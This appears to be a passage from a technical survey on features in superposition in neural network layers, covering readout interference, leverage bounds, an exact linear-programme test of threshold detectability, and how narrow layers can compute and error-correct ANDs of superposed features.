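The pseudoinverse has the least squared interference but the largest error with two active features, because its two small interference entries have the same sign and add up. Without a constant, the best readout for two active features is a shortened transpose. Adding a constant of −0.3 to the output of the unshortened transpose lowers the error further, to 0.3. We therefore need to fix s and decide whether to allow a constant before solving the linear programme.

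For unit-length feature vectors with coherence μ, scaling down the transpose can reduce its error without any optimisation. Juditsky and Nemirovski divide it by 1 + μ, which brings every entry of M within μ/(1 + μ) of the corresponding entry of the identity. In the triangle, μ is 1/2, so the readout is (2/3)φ_i and the error with one active feature is 1/3. Both match the earlier result for the best readout without a constant.

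Researchers who do not know Φ often fit R to labelled activations by least squares. The fitted R depends on which features occur in the sample. Borobia and colleagues warn that a feature absent from the sample gets a readout of all zeros, so its gain is zero and rescaling cannot correct the readout.

### The code's share and the readout's share

High interference can come from the feature vectors or from a poor choice of readouts. To separate the two, Borobia and colleagues compare three totals, all with gains of 1: the squared interference that R actually produces, the least that any readout of Φ could produce, and the rank-trace floor, which no feature vectors can beat. The least total for a given Φ is the sum of 1/h_i − 1 over all features, and the floor is m(m − d)/d. The ratio of measured interference to the floor is then a product:

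measured/floor = (least for Φ/floor) × (measured/least for Φ)

The first ratio on the right is the code factor, which depends only on the feature vectors, and the second is the readout factor. Both factors are at least 1.

In the triangle, K is 3/2 times the identity, so each leverage is 2/3 and the least squared interference per feature is 3/2 − 1 = 1/2. The total over three features is 3/2, which equals the floor, so the code factor is 1. Reading out with the transpose gives two interference entries of −1/2 in each row, whose squares also add up to 1/2, so the readout factor is 1 as well.

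For *cat*, *happy* and *question*, the floor is again 1.5, but the least total for these vectors is 1.69, and the transpose gives a total of 2.0. The transpose's total is 1.33 times the floor, which is the product of a code factor of 1.13 and a readout factor of 1.18. Switching to the calibrated pseudoinverse would remove the readout factor, but reducing the code factor would require different feature vectors.

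The code factor measures how unevenly the leverages are spread. If q = d/m is the average leverage, the least total for Φ exceeds the floor by

the sum of (h_i − q)²/(q²h_i) over all features

Dividing by h_i gives features with low leverage more weight. In the example the excess is 0.19, and *happy*, which has the lowest leverage, accounts for 0.125 of it.

The transpose gets closer to the floor as the number of features per neuron grows. For m random unit vectors in d dimensions, the average squared inner product is 1/d, so the transpose's ratio to the floor is about m/(m − d). This ratio is 2 with twice as many features as neurons and 1.07 with 16 times as many. In layers of 128 neurons, Borobia and colleagues measured 1.999 and 1.066. With the larger number of features, the calibrated pseudoinverse lowered the ratio to 1.001.

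The calibrated pseudoinverse has a readout factor of 1 for any feature vectors. A ratio computed with it therefore measures only the feature vectors and provides no evidence about the readout a network actually uses.

### Small numbers that mislead

Shrinking R makes its interference look smaller, as it did in the triangle. With a leverage of 1/16, the ordinary pseudoinverse has a squared interference of only about 0.06, but its gain is also 1/16. Rescaling it to a gain of 1 raises the squared interference to 15. This problem may not show up in the mean-square error. Adding the pseudoinverse's squared gain error to its squared interference gives 1 − h_i, or about 0.94. A readout that always returns 0 has a total of 1, which is only slightly worse. In 25 of 36 cases in the unconstrained optimiser runs mentioned earlier, at least one gain was practically zero, so Borobia and colleagues could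 not calibrate the readout.

Calibration can also reveal enormous interference when a gain is small but not zero. Borobia and colleagues drew readouts at random, without regard to the feature vectors, and after calibration some had interference more than 300 million times the floor.

Leverage changes if we rescale only one feature vector, so Borobia and colleagues give every feature vector length 1 before comparing matrices. Multiplying all the activations by the same invertible matrix leaves every leverage unchanged, even when it makes the readings much more sensitive to noise, so leverage doesn't measure robustness to noise.

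An average over inputs can hide a readout's worst errors. If exactly s features are active, chosen at random from all m, and the gain is 1, the mean-square error of feature i's reading is

(s(m − s) × (sum of the squared interference entries) + s(s − 1) × (sum of the entries)²) / (m(m − 1))

as Borobia and colleagues derive for all the readings together. Suppose that there are 1,000 features and that row i has three interference entries of 0.5 and zeros everywhere else. With three active features, the root-mean-square error is about 0.05, but the worst-case error is 1.5. Only one input in 166 million reaches it, because all three interfering features must be active. No cut-off works on every input even with two active features, because P₂ equals the gain.

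The average also depends on how often features are active together. If the three interfering features are each active on 1% of inputs, the root-mean-square interference is about 0.09 when they are active independently and 0.15 when they are always active together. The mean square is nearly three times as large in the second case, although M is the same.

Random matrices come close to the rank-trace floor, so a trained layer's closeness to it does not show that training has arranged the features well. Borobia and colleagues drew seven random matrices with between 4.5 and 85.3 features per dimension, and all had code factors between 1.0000 and 1.0005. A code factor near 1 requires only that all the leverages be close to d/m, as they are in a large random matrix. Smaller random matrices are a little further from the floor, at about 1.02 for 100 features in 50 dimensions. A trained layer's code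 factor therefore needs to be compared with that of random vectors of the same shape.

A layer can reach the floor exactly even when pairs of features share the same vector. Suppose 512 neurons hold 1,024 features, and each neuron's axis is the feature vector of two features. Then K is twice the identity, every leverage is 1/2 and the code factor is exactly 1. The two features on an axis produce the same activation vector when either is active alone, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish them.

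Sorting each row reveals the problem. With the transpose, each row has a gain of 1, one interference entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so P₁ equals the gain and no cut-off works even with one active feature. Random vectors of the same shape, read with the calibrated pseudoinverse, have almost the same squared interference per feature, about 1. But it is spread over 1,023 entries with a typical size of 0.03, so a cut-off still works when several of them add together.

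## Testing whether any readout can detect a feature

Sorting a row of M shows whether one particular readout has a cut-off that works on every input. If it has none, another readout of the same feature might have one, but fitting a readout to data can miss it. Borobia and colleagues fitted linear probes to 80 small networks trained with a fourth-power loss. The fit could have chosen the network's own output weights, which in all 80 networks scored better than the chosen probe on the validation data used to select it.

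Borobia and colleagues therefore also give an exact test that involves no fitting. The test computes a number κ_i, called the collision frontier, for each feature i from Φ alone. When at most s Boolean features are active, some thresholded linear score detects feature i on every input if and only if κ_i is greater than s.

### When the two hulls meet

The admissible inputs with feature i produce one set of activation vectors, and the admissible inputs without it produce another. The convex hull of each set consists of all weighted averages of its vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A working readout and threshold exist exactly when the two hulls have no point in common.

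The score of a weighted average of inputs is the same weighted average of their scores. So if every active input scores above t and every inactive input scores at most t, then every point in the active hull scores above t and every point in the inactive hull scores at most t, which means the hulls can't share a point. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet, consider the shortest line segment from the inactive hull to the active hull. Its direction works as a readout vector, and the score at its midpoint works as a threshold.

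There are far too many inputs to list, but the hulls have a short description. The weighted averages of Boolean lists with at most s ones are exactly the lists whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most s. A point in the inactive hull is therefore Φu, where u is such a list with u_i = 0. A point in the active hull is φ_i + Φv, where v is a similar list whose entries add up to at most s − 1. The hulls meet if Φu = φ_i + Φv for some u and v. Writing z = u − v turns this into

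φ_i = (the sum of z_j φ_j over all other features j), with every z_j between −1 and 1

So a collision requires a weighted sum of the other feature vectors that equals φ_i. The positive weights come from u and may add up to at most s. The negative weights come from v, and their sizes may add up to at most s − 1. The smallest s that permits a collision is therefore found by minimising

max(sum of the positive weights, 1 + sum of the sizes of the negative weights)

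over all such z. The minimum is κ_i. Splitting each weight into a positive and a negative part makes this a linear programme.

If κ_i is 7.4, some readout detects the feature with up to seven active features, but none does with eight. If κ_i is exactly 7, no readout detects it with seven. If no z satisfies the constraints, κ_i is infinite and the feature is detectable no matter how many others are active.

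### Two examples by hand

In the triangle, φ₂ and φ₃ point in different directions, so only one combination of them gives φ₁. Since the three vectors sum to zero, that combination is φ₁ = −φ₂ − φ₃. The positive weights sum to 0 and the absolute values of the negative weights sum to 2, so κ₁ = max(0, 1 + 2) = 3. This matches the earlier result that detection works with two active features and fails with three.

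The features *cat*, *happy* and *question*, with vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1), have very different frontiers. Matching the coordinates of *happy* gives

φ_happy = 0.6 φ_cat − 0.8 φ_question

so κ is max(0.6, 1.8) = 1.8. A threshold can detect *happy* when only one feature is active at a time, but not when two can be. For *cat*, the weight on *happy* would have to be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which is above the limit of 1. For *question*, it would have to be −1.25. Both of these features have infinite frontiers, and a threshold detects them even when all three features are active.

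### Proof of failure and margin of success

When detection fails, the solution of the linear programme gives a proof that anyone can check without rerunning the programme or trusting the solver. For *happy* with two active features, mixing the input {*happy*, *question*} with weight 0.8 and {*happy*} with weight 0.2 gives the average activation vector (0.6, 0). Mixing {*cat*} with weight 0.6 and the empty input with weight 0.4 gives the same vector. If a threshold detected *happy*, the first average would score above it and the second would not, which is impossible because the two averages are equal.

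In a larger layer, u and v have many fractional entries. To turn u into actual inputs, we can lay segments of length u_j end to end, pick a starting point between 0 and 1, and place marks one unit apart from there. The features whose segments contain a mark form one inactive input. No input has more than s active features, and averaging the inputs over all starting points gives u. The same procedure with v gives active inputs, once feature i is added to each.

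By Radon's theorem, a result about intersecting hulls, such a proof needs at most d + 2 inputs. The example above uses four, which is d + 2 for d = 2. The software of Borobia and colleagues doesn't reduce its proofs to this minimum, but on the matrices they examined, the proofs were about that size anyway. The listed inputs can also be used to test a nonlinear decoder, which may classify all of them correctly.

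When detection succeeds, the distance δ between the hulls determines how much noise it can withstand. The readout along the shortest segment between the hulls, scaled to length 1, gives every active input a score at least δ above every inactive one. With the threshold midway between the lowest active score and the highest inactive score, no disturbance of the activation vector shorter than δ/2 can change a decision. No other linear rule guarantees a noise margin larger than δ/2.

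In the triangle, the hulls are 1 apart with one active feature, so the margin is 1/2. With two active features, the nearest points are (0, 0) and (1/2, 0), so the margin is 1/4. With three, both hulls contain the origin, so the margin is 0. The frontier alone doesn't give these margins. Multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix leaves κ unchanged, as it does leverage, but can shrink the margins to almost 0.

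### Graded features need a minimum strength

Suppose that an active feature can have any strength from α to 1. The hardest case for detection is an active feature i at its minimum strength while the others may be at full strength. Repeating the derivation with αφ_i in place of φ_i raises the limit on the weights from 1 to 1/α, and κ_i becomes the minimum of

max(α × sum of the positive weights, 1 + α × sum of the sizes of the negative weights)

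For the triangle, κ = 1 + 2α. When two features are active, a readout can detect a feature if α is 0.6 (κ = 2.2) but not if α is 0.5 (κ = 2).

The change can also be abrupt. *Cat* has an infinite frontier when its minimum strength is above 0.6, but the frontier drops to 1.8 at 0.6. A text about cats at strength 0.6 has the activation vector (0.6, 0), which is also the average of {*happy*} with weight 0.2 and {*happy*, *question*} with weight 0.8.

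As α approaches 0, κ_i approaches 1 for any feature whose vector is a combination of the others. We should therefore choose α based on how weak the feature can be and still matter.

### Limits from the width and from leverage

If a layer of width d has at least d + 2 features, thresholds can't detect all of them when more than about d/2 are active, however well the layer arranges them.

For any d + 2 feature vectors, there are weights c_j, not all zero, that sum to 0 and satisfy Σ c_j φ_j = 0. We can scale the weights so that the largest absolute value is 1, and let i be a feature whose weight has that absolute value. Because the weights sum to 0, the positive weights and the negative weights have the same total absolute value T. One of these two groups has at most d/2 + 1 members, each with absolute value at most 1, so T ≤ d/2 + 1. Solving Σ c_j φ_j = 0 for φ_i gives an admissible z for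 which both quantities in the definition of κ_i equal T, so κ_i ≤ d/2 + 1.

The argument applies to every group of d + 2 features, so at most d + 1 features in the whole layer can have a frontier above the ceiling. Two pairs of opposite unit vectors in the plane reach the ceiling, which is d/2 = 1 here, because each of the four features has κ = 2 and thresholds therefore work with one active feature. The ceiling does not apply to the triangle, which has only d + 1 features, so its frontier can be 3.

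When features far outnumber neurons, leverage gives a much lower limit. The smallest possible sum of squared weights z_j² that reproduces φ_i is h_i/(1 − h_i), where h_i is the leverage of feature i. A sum of m − 1 absolute values is at most √(m − 1) times the root of the sum of their squares, so Borobia and colleagues obtain

κ_i ≤ 1 + √((m − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i)), provided that h_i is at most 1/2

For s = 2, this means that a feature with leverage 1/m or less is undetectable.

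Leverages average d/m, so at least one feature has leverage at most d/m. If m is at least 2d, substituting d/m gives a frontier of at most 1 + 1/ρ for that feature, where ρ is the rank-trace floor on the largest interference entry. With a million features and 10,000 neurons, this is 101.5, so thresholds cannot detect every feature when 102 are active, whatever the feature vectors are. The d/2 ceiling would still allow 5,000 active features, so it is mainly useful for layers with only slightly more features than neurons. For very large m, the lower bound of Garg and colleagues reduces the possible s further, because that bound also grows with the logarithm of m.

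The leverage bound can be loose for a particular matrix. In one network, it guaranteed failure with 11 active features, but the measured frontier was 4. The bound also can't show that a readout will succeed. In the earlier layer of 512 neurons whose axes each carry two features, every leverage is 1/2, yet every κ is 1 because each feature has an exact duplicate.

### Corrections to the first version

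The first version of the paper omitted the condition that h_i is at most 1/2 and stated the bound for every leverage below 1. That version fails for *cat*, which has a leverage of 0.82. The formula gives 4.0, but the frontier is infinite. The weights with the smallest sum of squares violate the limit of 1, so they don't describe a mixture of admissible inputs. This can't happen when the leverage is at most 1/2, because the squared weights then add up to at most 1.

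An outside audit found this error and two others. The paper's first version treated a feature with κ = 1 as detectable when it is the only active feature. Detection requires κ > s, so such a feature cannot be detected at any positive s, as the duplicates show. The paper also stated that the ordinary pseudoinverse gives the unit-gain readout with the least squared interference, but the gain-calibrated pseudoinverse is the one that does.

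The paper's numerical tests missed the leverage error because they sampled only cases where the statement is true. For the same reason, the error did not affect the paper's measurements, which used the bound only for the lowest leverage in each network. The highest of these values across 180 networks was 0.4885. Anyone who cites the first version for a feature with higher leverage should check the claim against the linear programme.

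### The null space property and group testing

Compressed sensing has a similar test for nonlinear decoders. The null space of Φ is the set of all lists w for which Φw = 0, and putting −1 in position i of the list z gives one of them. To define κ_i, we take the null-space lists in which entry i has the largest absolute value, and scale each list so that this value is 1. For each list, we total the positive entries and the absolute values of the negative entries separately, and keep the larger total. κ_i is the smallest value this larger total can take.

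Basis pursuit recovers every list with at most s nonzero entries if and only if Φ has the null space property, meaning that in every nonzero list in the null space, the s entries with the largest absolute values make up less than half of the total absolute value. Boolean features are never negative, so a weaker condition is enough. *Sparse Recovery of Positive Signals with Minimal Expansion* (2009) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering every non-negative list with at most s active entries. *Recovery of Binary Sparse Signals with Biased Measurement Matrices* (2018) reviews the geometric version, in which the search recovers a list if the face formed by its active features remains a face after projection by Φ.

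If κ_i exceeds s for every feature, this non-negative search also recovers every list with at most s active features. If it failed on one, some nonzero null-space list would have negative entries only at the active features, and its entries would sum to 0 or less. We can scale this list so that its largest entry in absolute value has absolute value 1. The negative entries, of which there are at most s, then total at most s in absolute value, and the positive entries total no more than the negative ones do in absolute value. The feature with the largest entry in absolute value would therefore have κ ≤ s, which contradicts the assumption.

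The converse fails badly in wide layers because, as shown earlier, the search can work with a width of order s log(m/s), while thresholds for all features need a width that grows almost as fast as s². A low κ is therefore evidence against a linear readout, but not against a nonlinear one.

The null space property is hard to verify because it covers every set of s features at once, and researchers usually rely on relaxed versions of the problem. Borobia and colleagues say κ_i is easy to compute because it concerns only one feature, not because of a better algorithm.

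Group testing is an even older related problem, studied by Kautz and Singleton in 1964. In quantitative group testing, the goal is to identify every positive sample from the number of positives in each pool. The designer usually chooses the pools and can use any decoder. The collision frontier instead concerns one feature and a given matrix, with a decoder limited to a weighted sum and a threshold.

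No threshold can detect *happy* when as many as two features may be active, but another kind of readout can. All eight combinations of *cat*, *happy* and *question* produce different activation vectors, so a lookup table could identify every active feature, even when all three are active.

### Rare failures and incomplete matrices

A frontier below s means that every linear rule fails on at least one admissible input, but that input may almost never occur. For example, with 65,536 random feature vectors in 4,096 dimensions and up to 68 active features, the leverage bound guarantees that some feature is undetectable in the worst case. But the typical interference in one reading, √(s/d), is only 0.13, so a reading of an absent feature would exceed a cut-off of 1/2 on about one input in 20,000. Across all the features, that is still about three false alarms per input.

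One can measure such typical errors directly for a given matrix by drawing random sets of active features and counting the errors, but this requires many draws. Even fifty successes in fifty trials show only that the success rate is at least about 93%, at the 95% confidence level.

As with sorting, the test can be too pessimistic if some features exclude one another. When the features form groups in which at most one can be active, we can keep the test exact by requiring u and v each to sum to at most 1 within every group, and setting v to zero for the other features in feature i's group.

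The test also assumes that Φ is known. Adding a feature vector can only lower the frontiers of the existing features, because the programme then has one more vector to combine. A matrix that omits real features can therefore make detection look safer than it is. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have the opposite effect if it contains directions that are never active on real data. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge this problem but can't resolve it from the dictionary alone.

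The linear programme applies only when activations are additive. After a ReLU, for example, the activation vector is ReLU(Φb), and the hulls no longer have a simple description. Researchers can still sample inputs and check whether a linear rule separates them. A collision within the sample proves that no linear rule works for all inputs, but a rule that separates the sample may fail on inputs left out. In a comparison by Borobia and colleagues, sampling overestimated the exact frontier by up to 7.93 active features.

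Even a correct finding of failure does not settle whether the feature is present in the layer. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, two features have opposite vectors on a single neuron, and both have κ = 2. Thresholds detect either feature perfectly if the two are never active together, but fail if they can be.

### Computing time

Each feature requires its own linear programme. In networks with 200 neurons and 400 features, Borobia and colleagues solved each programme in 0.32 seconds, which comes to about two minutes for a whole network. At 400 neurons and 800 features, they computed every frontier in 30 networks in a few hours on ten processors. The time per feature grows steeply with the network's width, and they don't know at what size the exact test becomes impractical.

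They tried to save time by testing only the features with the lowest leverage, but this was unreliable. Low leverage guarantees a low frontier, but the feature with the lowest frontier need not have low leverage. In trained networks with 400 neurons, the shortcut found the feature with the lowest frontier in only 2 of 10 cases, although it overestimated the minimum frontier by only about 0.04 on average. For dictionaries with tens of thousands of features, they used the leverage bound alone, which takes seconds to compute and can prove that a feature is undetectable at a given s, but not that it is detectable.

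## What each guarantee gives the next layer

A feature that a probe can detect is useful to a network only if later layers can compute with it. A single neuron can compute AND or OR from two readings with a small uniform error. The errors build up over many layers unless the network removes them, and a layer in superposition has too few neurons to correct every feature separately.

### AND and OR from two readings

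Suppose that the readings r₁ · a and r₂ · a are within ε of two Boolean features, with ε below 1/2. One neuron in the next layer can compute their AND:

ReLU(r₁ · a + r₂ · a − 1)

With exact readings, the sum inside the ReLU would be 1 if both features are active, 0 if one is, and −1 if neither is. The two errors together shift this sum by less than 2ε, so the output is within 2ε of the right answer. The same argument gives OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ · a − r₂ · a), again within 2ε.

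If these outputs feed another layer of gates, the bound doubles again. A uniform error of 0.01 becomes 0.02 after one layer, 0.32 after five and 0.64 after six. At 0.64, a cut-off of 1/2 no longer guarantees the right decision. This worst case occurs when six layers of ANDs combine 64 active features and each is read as 0.99, which makes the final output 0.36 instead of 1. If the 64 errors were independent and typically 0.01 in size, the final error would typically be 0.08.

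When ε is below 1/4, a second neuron per gate removes the error altogether. Let x be the sum of the two readings. It is below 1 + 2ε when the AND is false and above 2 − 2ε when it is true, so

(ReLU(x − 1 − 2ε) − ReLU(x − 2 + 2ε)) / (1 − 4ε)

is exactly 0 in the first case and exactly 1 in the second.

Hänni and colleagues prove that features with a small uniform error compose, but they use a weaker layer, in which one neuron reads each feature and a weighted sum of the two outputs, plus a constant, approximates the AND. Even with exact readings, every such sum has an error of at least 1/4 on at least one of the four combinations of feature values. For features x and y, (x + y)/2 − 1/4 achieves this minimum. They also say that a wider layer can keep the error at ε, but leave its construction as an exercise. The two-neuron gate above solves that exercise for ε below 1/4.

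The factor of two is a worst case for the recipe, and better weights can give a smaller error. In the triangle with at most two active features, the best uniform error is 1/3. The AND neuron for features 1 and 2 then outputs 1/3 when both are active, an error of 2/3. It outputs 0 on the other six inputs, so multiplying the output by 3 makes the AND exact.

With two neurons per gate, a network of any depth can avoid accumulating errors. But it then has more neurons than features to compute, so it isn't in superposition.

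### When features are only separable

If a feature is separable and there are finitely many inputs, a gap separates its highest inactive score from its lowest active score. The same kind of neuron pair can map every score below the gap to 0 and every score above it to 1, and another layer can then compute AND or OR on these exact Boolean values without error. Threshold recovery on every Boolean input with at most s active features is therefore enough for further computation.

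A small gap requires large weights. If the gap is 0.001, the weights must multiply the score by 1,000, so a disturbance of 0.0005 that pushes a score into the gap can change the output by 1/2.

With infinitely many inputs, the gap can shrink to zero. Hänni and colleagues use this to argue that separable features need not compose. Their Theorem 9 states that there are two separable features whose AND and OR are not separable after any single ReLU layer. Their example is the square described earlier, with feature 1 active when x₁ is positive and feature 2 active when x₂ is positive.

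The example doesn't prove the theorem. Both features are active exactly when the smaller coordinate is positive, and three neurons are enough to compute the smaller coordinate:

min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A cut-off of 0 on this score separates the AND perfectly. For OR we need the larger coordinate, which is ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Separability requires only that active points score higher than inactive ones, by any amount, so a gentle slope is enough. This contradicts the printed proof, which relies on the claim that a separating score would have to be arbitrarily steep because active and inactive points can be arbitrarily close together.

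In this example, however, the uniform error cannot be below 1/2. The output of a ReLU layer is continuous, so two points just on either side of an edge get almost the same score, as with a single feature on the square.

The theorem becomes true as stated if we change the example so that feature 2 is also active when x₂ = 0. Each feature is still separable on its own. At a point with x₁ = 0 and x₂ > 0, the AND is inactive, but it is active just to the right. At a point with x₂ = 0 and x₁ > 0, the AND is active, but it is inactive just below. If a continuous score separated active from inactive points, its value at both of these points would have to equal the threshold. An active and an inactive point would then have the same score, which contradicts separability. The same argument works for OR, and for continuous networks of any depth.

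The theorem therefore depends on what happens exactly at the boundary. The size of the gap matters more in practice, and a small uniform error ε guarantees a gap of at least 1 − 2ε.

### All pairs in one layer

With a million features, a layer with one neuron for the AND of each pair would need about 500 billion neurons. Hänni and colleagues show that a much narrower layer can make all the ANDs readable at once when few features are active. They call this task *universal AND*.

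In the simplest version, each feature has its own input, so the inputs are not in superposition. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Its output is 0 if at most one feature in its subset is active, and otherwise one less than the number of active features in the subset. To read the AND of two features, we average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

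If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs 1, plus 1 for every other active feature in its subset. If only one is active, a neuron outputs more than 0 only when its subset contains another active feature. If neither is active, a neuron outputs more than 0 only when its subset contains at least two other active features. All the errors are positive, and they are small because most subsets contain few of the active features.

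Suppose there are m = 1 million features, five of them active, and 250,000 neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features, which includes any given feature with a probability of 2%, so any two features share about 100 neurons. On average over the random subsets, the reading of their AND is 1.06 if both are active, 0.08 if one is and 0.004 if neither is. For some of the 500 billion pairs, the reading will be much further from these averages. To bound the error for every pair, Hänni and colleagues make each pair share about log⁴ m neurons.

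For a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as a power of log m, but the power is high, with the proof using a width of order log⁸ m / ε². For a million features (m = 10⁶) and an error of ε = 0.1, this is about 130 billion neurons if the constant is 1, or roughly a quarter of the number of feature pairs. The advantage over using one neuron per pair becomes large only with far more features.

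### Inputs in superposition

When the inputs are in superposition, a neuron has no direct access to the features in its subset. Hänni and colleagues therefore use the sum of those features' readout vectors as the neuron's input weights. Every feature in the subset then contributes a small reading error, even if it is absent.

We can estimate the total, ignoring logarithms. Two features share neurons only if each subset contains a given feature with a probability of at least about 1/√d, so each subset has about m/√d members. Each reading error is about 1/√d in size. If the signs are random, the errors in one neuron add up to about

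√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

This is small only if d is larger than m^(2/3).

The paper's abstract gives a width of m^(2/3) for this result, but the theorem gives √m. The estimate supports the abstract, because at d = √m the noise in each neuron would grow as m^(1/8). A later theorem on small circuits also gives a width of √m, but its stated error of m^(−1/3) equals 1/√d at d = m^(2/3).

Random weights avoid this problem in a single layer. Hänni and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer with normally distributed weights also makes every pairwise AND readable, with an error of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. The number of features can be any fixed power of the width. Only the active features contribute to the input of a neuron with random weights, because the neuron does not read the thousands of absent ones.

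Let x and y be the amounts that two features add to a neuron's input when they are active. The readout gives the neuron a positive weight if x and y have the same sign and an equally large negative weight if they don't. If either feature is inactive, the sign of its x or y doesn't affect the neuron's output, so the positive and negative contributions cancel on average. If both are active, |x + y| tends to be larger in neurons where the signs agree. A ReLU's average output grows with the size of its input, so these neurons contribute more and the reading is positive.

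The strength of this response depends on how many other features are active. If x and y have variance 1, it averages 0.23 per neuron when only the two features are active, but about 0.025 when 100 others are also active. A readout with a fixed scale can't suit both cases, so the theorem first assumes that all activation vectors have nearly the same length. Hänni and colleagues then remove this assumption by adding two layers that equalise the lengths.

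With 10,000 neurons and two active features, a reading that should be 0 is typically off by about 0.04.

### Error correction with fewer neurons than features

A chain of such layers has the same problem as the chain of single gates, because each layer starts from readings that are already slightly wrong. Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It rounds the neurons' values, since there are too few neurons to round each feature.

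The correction layer first gives each feature a new code by assigning it random weights of +1 or −1 on about √(d/s) randomly chosen neurons. Exact feature values would give every neuron a whole number, but the layer has only approximate readings, so each neuron holds a whole number plus noise. A staircase function built from eight ReLUs then rounds any value within 1/3 of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 to that whole number, which removes the noise completely from every neuron whose whole number is in this range and whose noise is smaller than 1/3.

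Overlaps in the new code then introduce a new error. A feature shares about one neuron in total with the s active features, so a readout that averages over the feature's √(d/s) neurons is off by about √(s/d), whatever the error was before the correction.

The noise in each neuron limits how many features the layer can handle. About m/√(sd) features write to each neuron, so their reading errors add up to about ε√(m/√(sd)). When ε is near √(s/d), this total stays below a constant only if m is at most of order d^1.5/√s. Ignoring the factor of √s, this is the same as the condition d > m^(2/3) from the AND layer.

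At ordinary widths, the constants can cancel the benefit. If a layer has d = 10,000 neurons and s = 4 active features, and four standard deviations of noise must stay below 1/3, the layer can correct only about 3,500 features, fewer than it has neurons. With four active features, it can correct more features than it has neurons only above a width of about 80,000, and each neuron in this count consists of a staircase of eight ReLUs.

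Hänni and colleagues build deep networks by alternating AND layers with correction layers. For a circuit of depth L with m gates per layer and at most s active values in every layer, the network needs width m^(2/3)s², up to logarithmic factors, and depth 2L. The limit on active values rules out a gate that simply negates a rare feature, because its output would almost always be active.

The theorem covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit this sparse, where "negligible" means shrinking faster than any power of 1/m. For large m, the theorem can fail to cover some of these inputs only if s grows with m. If s is fixed, there are only about m^s inputs, so a negligible fraction of them is less than one input.

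The randomness is in the network's weights, so an input chosen without knowledge of them is extremely unlikely to cause a failure, even if someone chose it for that purpose. But when s grows, someone who knows the weights might be able to find an input that causes one.

Errors also build up when a network holds many small networks in superposition. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects an earlier analysis whose error calculation was wrong for more than one layer. Suppose that T small networks of width w share a layer of width d, and that at most z of them are active on any input. Signals from the active networks spill over into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer. If nothing stopped this, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Tw/d). With 1,000 networks of width 10 in 1,000 neurons, the error would more than triple at every layer.

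The corrected construction requires inactive networks to ignore small disturbances, so neurons used only by inactive networks output exactly 0. The layer can then hold up to about d²/(z²w²) small networks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The largest errors first appear in the second layer, so an experiment with only one computing layer can't show whether a network has learned to suppress them.

### Near-quadratic capacity

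Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also clean the neurons after each stage. Their network computes m′ ANDs of specified pairs of features, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. A width of order √m′ log m′ is enough, and a width of order √(m′ log m′) is necessary. So a layer of d neurons can compute about d²/log² d features, which is close to the upper limit of order d²/log d for any method.

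The lower bound comes from counting the orders in which the m′ outputs can appear. Each of the m′! orders is a different task, and a network with a fixed architecture needs different parameters for each one. It therefore needs about log₂(m′!) bits of parameters for almost every order. For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits. A square weight matrix with 8 bits per weight can hold this many only if the layer has at least about 1,520 neurons.

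Allowing errors hardly lowers this number. If the network may be wrong on 10% of the m′ inputs that each activate exactly one of the specified pairs, it still needs 14.5 million bits. In earlier sections, allowing errors on rare inputs reduced the width needed for *reading* features from order s² log m to order s log m. The saving is much smaller here, where the parameters have to record what the network computes.

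When there are many features, computing them takes far more neurons than representing them. With the polynomial vectors described earlier, 6,241 neurons can represent a trillion features with a uniform error below 0.4 when at most five are active, but computing a trillion specified ANDs with one matrix of 8-bit weights requires at least 2.2 million neurons.

In the construction, each input feature has a code of about log m randomly chosen neurons, and its readout averages over them. Each output also has its own random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call a channel. Each active input of an AND adds 1 to its channel. The channel's neurons subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, so they respond only if both inputs are active. The next step averages over each channel and writes the result into a new code for the outputs. Multiplying the matrices in advance leaves only d × d weight matrices, so the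 network doesn't need a neuron for each feature.

After each stage, two ReLU layers turn every neuron value of at most 1/4 into exactly 0 and every value of at least 3/4 into exactly 1. No error passes to the next stage, so the number of stages is unlimited. The codes are random, but the designer can test every pair of active inputs and draw new codes until every output is right, so the finished network is correct on every admissible input.

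Channels work well only if each input is used in at most about m′^(1/4) outputs. Adler and Shavit use other codes for inputs used in more outputs. One of these codes includes a neuron that switches off part of the layer when two of the most-used inputs are active together.

This switch works only if at most two features are active. To allow v active features, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and assign features to copies at random, so that every pair of active features appears without the other active features in at least one copy. This multiplies the width by a factor of order v2^v log m. For ten active features, v2^v is 10,240, while the factor s² in the width of Hänni and colleagues' deep networks is 100.

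The restriction to two active features also limits what a deep network can do. Two active features form only one pair, so at most one AND can be true. A second layer of ANDs then has nothing to combine, unless the first layer also passes some features on unchanged. An interesting deep computation needs more active features, which brings in the exponential factor.

### How the bounds fit together

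The main results, with widths up to constant factors and, in the first two rows, up to powers of log m, are:

| Task | Width | Active features | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make all pairwise ANDs of m features readable in one random layer (Hänni and colleagues) | any fixed power of m | at most s, fixed | every input |
| Run a deep circuit with m gates per layer (Hänni and colleagues) | m^(2/3)s² | at most s in every layer | all but a negligible fraction |
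| Compute m′ specified ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | √m′ log m′ | at most 2 | every input |
| Lower bound for m′ specified ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | √(m′ log m′) | 2 | even if almost half of the test inputs may fail |

The first row is consistent with the lower bound in the last, even though a random layer can make m(m − 1)/2 ANDs readable with far fewer than m neurons. The lower bound holds because the parameters must specify which task the network performs. Universal AND is a single task, so the bound is zero. Adler and Shavit also derive a bound for networks whose outputs may appear in any order, where the parameters only have to specify *which* pairs the network combines. This bound is also zero for universal AND, because there is only one way to combine all the pairs.

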